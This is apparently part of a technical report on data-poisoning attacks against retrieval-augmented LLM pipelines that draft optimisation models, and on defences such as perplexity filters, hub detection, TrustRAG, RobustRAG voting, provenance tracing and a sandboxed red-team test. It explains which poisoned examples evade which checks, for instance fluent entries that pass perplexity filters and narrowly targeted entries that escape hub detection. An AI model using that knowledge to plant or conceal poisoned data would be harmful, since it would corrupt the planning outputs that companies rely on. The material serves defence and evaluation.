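Three are enough for the pump factory. The first is the original, and the second raises the contract from 10 pumps to 30. The third keeps the original contract but cuts the profit on a valve from £20 to £10, so that the factory should make only pumps. The table shows the profit the solver would report for each version of the formulation.

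| Stored formulation | Original numbers | Contract for 30 pumps | Valves earn £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | £1,800 | £1,700 | £1,500 |
| Machine limit missing | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Labour limit missing | £1,900 | £1,700 | £1,500 |
| Contract missing | £1,800 | £1,800 | £1,500 |
| Valves can be negative | £1,800 | £1,700 | Unbounded |

Each of the last three errors shows up in only one column. A check using the original numbers would catch the missing labour limit, but not the missing contract or the negative valves.

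A data set is useful if removing the constraint would change the optimal value. It isn't enough for the best plan to meet the constraint exactly, because it might do so anyway. With a contract for 20 pumps, for example, the best plan makes exactly 20, but it would make 20 without the contract too.

The reviewer also needs a way to check the answers. For missing constraints, comparing the plan with the description may be enough. With a contract for 30 pumps, the faulty formulation still gives a plan for 20, and the reviewer can see that this breaks the contract without a reference optimum. A plan that obeys every rule but earns too little is harder to catch. To find such errors, a second modeller could write a formulation from the description alone, and software could compare its optimal value with that of the stored formulation on every data set. Whoever submitted the example shouldn't choose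 the data sets, because they could choose numbers that hide the error.

Covering every stated constraint can still miss errors in the unstated ones. For instance, a make-or-buy example with M fixed at 80 might wrongly let the yes/no variable z take fractional values. With a demand of 80, it gives the right cost whether the fixed cost is £100 or £300. With a demand of 40 and a fixed cost of £100, it sets z to 0.5 and gives a cost of £130, when the true cost is £180. A reviewer would find this error only if they thought to vary the demand, so the method works best when someone first lists the rules that the description leaves unstated.

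Computing time is negligible for problems of this size, but the time people spend depends on the size of the library. If preparing the data sets and answers took half an hour per example, SyntAGM's 22 examples would take 11 hours and Roy's 500 would take 250. Reviewers could use a judge such as OptArgus to choose which examples to check first. Its false alarms would matter less here than in daily use, because each would add only one review.

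### Filtering what the retriever returns

Several filters look for text that reads unnaturally. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gave the successive words of a text the probabilities p_1 to p_n, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) / n).

If every word in a text had a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Character strings tuned to match a query tend to have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

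Fluent planted texts are hard to detect by their perplexity. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of planted and clean texts overlapped considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a perplexity filter reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%. The filter worked better against their version of AgentPoison, which contains a tuned trigger string. It cut that attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 100% to 57%, but made no difference on Natural Questions.

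Such a filter is even less likely to catch a poisoned formulation with an accurate description, because leaving out a constraint doesn't make the remaining lines harder to predict.

A related precaution that needs no extra resources is to use a retriever that scores texts by cosine similarity. Some retrievers instead use the dot product of the text's and query's embeddings, which favours embeddings with a large magnitude, whereas cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that make a system refuse any question containing a trigger phrase. On Natural Questions, the attacks succeeded 81% and 97% of the time with the dot product, but 35% and 0% of the time with cosine similarity.

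Hub detection looks at how often the retriever returns each entry instead of how it reads. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and records each entry's hit rate h, giving more weight to hits near the top of the results. In essence, it then calculates

z = (h − median of all hit rates) / (median distance from that median).

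Medians are useful here because a hub distorts the mean. Suppose five entries have hit rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 30%. The last entry scores 27 with this formula but would score only 2 with the mean and standard deviation. The scanner also checks whether an entry's hits come from many unrelated subjects and whether those hits persist when the queries change slightly.

In two tests, each with 10 planted hubs among about 5,000 images, a reviewer who checked the 10 highest-scoring entries would have found nine of the hubs, and checking 20 would have found them all. In a collection of financial texts, the top five entries were the five planted ones. Habler and colleagues also scanned a million real web passages with nothing planted in them. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the other collections had scored 13 to 17. The gap might be different for hubs planted among the web passages.

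Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. When the library contained 10 of these hubs and 15 harmless entries that appeared for all kinds of query, the harmless entries filled the whole review list. Restricting the sample queries to the targeted subject recovered all 10 hubs.

A poisoned furniture example may not be a hub. It needs to appear only for furniture requests, when a good furniture example should appear too, and Habler and colleagues acknowledge that rarely retrieved items can escape detection. The statistics are also nearly useless for small libraries. Habler and colleagues treat a hit rate of 20–50% as suspicious, but the average example in SyntAGM's library appears in 14% of prompts, so a popular, sound example could easily reach that range. Hit counts would still help decide which examples a person should check first, since an error in a popular example affects the most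 plans.

TrustRAG, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, first sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters by their embeddings and discards a cluster if it is suspiciously tight, because texts planted together tend to be very similar. The language model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining texts, discards those that conflict, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

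The two stages deal with different attacks. With one planted text per question and Llama 3.1 8B as the model, PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% of the time on Natural Questions. Clustering alone reduced this to 50%, and adding the second stage reduced it to 9%. At the highest poisoning rate, clustering alone reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%. The full system took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval.

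Zhang and colleagues tested it independently and confirmed that it stops attacks. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, where the undefended system answered 82% of the targeted questions correctly before any attack.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG (black-box), attacker's answers | PoisonedRAG (black-box), correct answers | CorruptRAG, attacker's answers | CorruptRAG, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
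| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Filter for long embeddings | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

They also found that in many settings, accuracy with TrustRAG was more than 20 points below that of an ordinary system not under attack, a drawback that Zhou and colleagues' figures barely show. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 56–61% with TrustRAG under targeted attacks and 92% with the ordinary system without an attack. TrustRAG's first stage often discarded every retrieved text, even when all of them were sound. The problem was worst when the collection contained many correct texts on the same question.

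In a good example library, the correct furniture examples are likely to resemble one another, especially if a language model generated them from the same seed problem. A filter that treats tight clusters as suspicious might therefore drop three correct furniture examples and keep the bakery example.

The second stage has a different weakness, which is that the model apparently makes very little use of the retrieved texts and answers mostly from memory. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TrustRAG was right 82% of the time with no poisoning and 83% of the time at the highest poisoning rate. Answering from memory is acceptable for general knowledge, but a company that stores examples to teach the model its own conventions would lose their benefit.

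Trusting older entries less, as Sunil and colleagues proposed for agent memory, wouldn't help either, because a textbook formulation doesn't become less correct with age.

### Drafting from one example at a time

If a poisoned example reaches the model, the pipeline can still limit its influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so one bad passage can affect only its own group's answer. RobustRAG then combines the answers, for example by keeping only the keywords that appear in many of them.

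With this design, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that the final answer will be correct whatever a limited number of planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They could prove this for 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about current events. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. Such a proof is possible only where useful clean passages outnumber malicious ones.

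Later tests of RobustRAG were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks on Natural Questions still succeeded 23–31% of the time, though they planted several texts per question, which can break that condition. Zhou and colleagues planted only one text per question, and the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 9–28% of the time, depending on the model. In their tests without an attack, RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 76% to 45%. It also took 11 to 12 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

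A modelling pipeline could apply the same idea by writing one draft formulation from each retrieved example and comparing the drafts. Suppose it writes five, each draft from a clean example is right with probability 0.8, and a draft from a poisoned example is always wrong. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least three are right when all five examples are clean is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

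If one is poisoned, at least three of the other four must be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.82.

The table gives the chance of a correct majority for other cases.

| Drafts | All examples clean | One poisoned | Two poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

With five drafts, one of them from a poisoned example, the vote is about as reliable as a single draft from a clean example. With three drafts, one of them poisoned, it is clearly worse. Pipelines such as Roy's, SyntAGM and MIRROR use only two or three examples at a time, so they would have to retrieve more, and the extra examples would be less relevant. Voting also works badly on hard problems. If clean drafts are right only 60% of the time, a vote of five with one poisoned draft has a correct majority only 48% of the time.

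The independence assumption is optimistic. The same model writes every draft from the same request, so an ambiguous sentence could mislead all of them at once. In the extreme case, where the clean drafts are all right or all wrong together, both 0.94 and 0.82 fall to 0.80, and the extra drafts bring no benefit. If models often leave out a labour limit anyway, two or three drafts could also share the attacker's error and win the vote. On the other hand, two right drafts might win if the wrong ones disagree with one another, a case treated as a failure in these figures.

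Keywords are a poor way to compare drafts, because two correct formulations can use different variables. Comparing optimal values is easier, but on the pump factory's original numbers, a draft with no contract constraint would have the same optimal value as the correct ones. The pipeline would therefore have to solve every draft on several data sets, as it would when admitting an example to the library.

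### Fixed examples, or none

A company could also use a fixed set of examples that someone has checked in full, instead of searching a library for each request. Someone could check the sample outputs in OptiMUS-0.3 this way, for example. An attacker would have no library to add to, but the company couldn't tailor the examples to each request.

Using no examples removes the risk entirely but reduces accuracy, by amounts that vary widely between systems. MIRROR lost about 4 points without retrieval, so poisoned examples would have to spoil about one in 18 of its correct answers before retrieval did more harm than good, if all wrong answers are equally bad. SyntAGM lost 20 points, so poisoned examples would have to spoil one in three. A company with a strong model and standard problems may therefore have little reason to run a searchable library, but one with an unusual modelling language has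 much more reason to.

Retrieving examples only when necessary is a compromise. Zhang and colleagues found that systems such as FLARE, which searches only when the model has low confidence in its unaided answer, were much harder to attack. In optimisation, this would protect ordinary production plans but leave unusual problems exposed, where a wrong example probably has the most influence.

The choice of model matters too, though some of the apparent resistance to poisoning comes from refusing to answer. In question-answering tests in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave a planted answer in only 3–10% of cases, but it gave no answer in 88–97%. A planning tool that failed to answer this often would be useless, even if it were safe.

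### Tracing a bad plan to its source

Once someone notices a bad plan, the owner needs to know whether an example caused it, and which one. Cui and Liu's tracing system, RAGCharacter, prepares for this by saving the exact prompt and output for every query, with a record of which retrieved text filled which part of the prompt.

When someone reports a wrong answer, the system hides one suspect entry, reruns the saved prompt and checks whether the answer changes. It tests up to five entries this way, then up to five sentences within the most suspicious entry, then up to 12 shorter passages, and finally narrows the best of these to a few words. Often it needs only one extra run, because it first tries hiding the text that matches the wrong answer.

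Cui and Liu tested the method on five kinds of attack and six models. Average F1 scores for finding the planted characters ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Earlier methods scored below 0.35, but most were designed to identify whole passages, so a comparison by character puts them at a disadvantage.

RAGCharacter can match a wrong answer to the text that contains it, but a plan for 10 pumps and 80 valves has no match in the library, because the stored factory had different numbers. The method also can't test a missing labour limit by hiding it, because there is no text to hide. The owner could still apply the same logic to whole examples by replacing each one in the saved prompt with a corrected version and checking whether the labour limit returns.

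One replay would prove little, because the limit can return even when the poisoned example is still in the prompt. If the model leaves out the limit 60% of the time with the poisoned example and 20% of the time without it, the limit will still return in 40% of replays when the owner removes only a harmless bakery example. Thirty replays of each removal should show a clear difference, with the limit returning about 12 times when the bakery example is missing and about 24 times when the poisoned one is.

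The owner should then remove the example from the library, keep a copy as evidence, and search the saved prompts for every other query that included it. Over 1,000 queries, an average example would appear in about six prompts with Roy's library and about 136 with SyntAGM's. The owner should rerun those queries without the example and compare the old and new formulations on more than the original data, because a latent error may not have affected the results yet. Plans that the company repeats every week should be checked first.

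If the pipeline adds its own outputs to the library, the error may also have spread. A new example that the model wrote with the poisoned one in its prompt could contain the same omission, and would remain after the original was removed. Provenance records should therefore list which examples were in the prompt when the pipeline generated each new one.

### A test on a copy of the library

A team can measure much of this on its own system without waiting for published experiments. It can run the same requests with a correct example and with an altered version, then compare the results.

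1. Copy the pipeline and its library to a separate environment with no connection to live planning. Label every altered example, and delete the copy afterwards so that none of them can return to the real library.
2. Collect about 100 requests that aren't in the library. Each needs a correct formulation and several data sets that make its constraints matter.
3. Choose a correct example and change one thing in its formulation, such as removing a limit or an on/off link. Leave its description alone.
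4. Run every request with the correct example, with the altered one and with no examples, keeping the model and settings the same. Repeat the runs if the model's output varies.
5. Inspect each formulation for the chosen error, record whether the pipeline's checks flagged it, and calculate what the plan would really earn or cost.

Suppose the altered example appears in the prompt for 60 of the 100 requests. The error occurs in 45 formulations with the altered example and in 15 with the correct one. The checks miss 18 of the 45 and 6 of the 15. These invented figures give three of the factors in the chain that leads to harm:

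| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |
| Copying | (45 − 15) / 60 | 0.50 |
| Escaping the checks | (18 − 6) / (45 − 15) | 0.40 |

Their product is 0.12, so once the poisoned example is in the library, it causes an unnoticed error in about one in eight requests. The subtractions remove the model's ordinary mistakes. The runs with no examples show whether retrieval is worth having.

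The loss for each plan is (v* − v) / |v*| for a maximisation problem, where v* is the best possible value and v is the value the plan would really achieve. For a minimisation problem, the numerator is v − v*. The pump factory with a reversed contract earns £1,700 instead of £1,800, a loss of 5.6%. Plans that break a real limit need to be counted separately, because the company can't achieve the value the solver reports for them.

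The team can repeat the comparison with each defence switched on. It should record how often the defence rejects good examples, how much it lowers accuracy with the correct library, and how much longer each query takes. If the altered example causes no extra errors in 100 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Xiang and colleagues warn that researchers have often declared a defence robust after testing it against a weak attack, only for a stronger one to defeat it. This test has a similar weakness because it covers only the errors the team thought to plant. Its results also apply only to the model and retriever tested, so the team would need to run it again after changing either.
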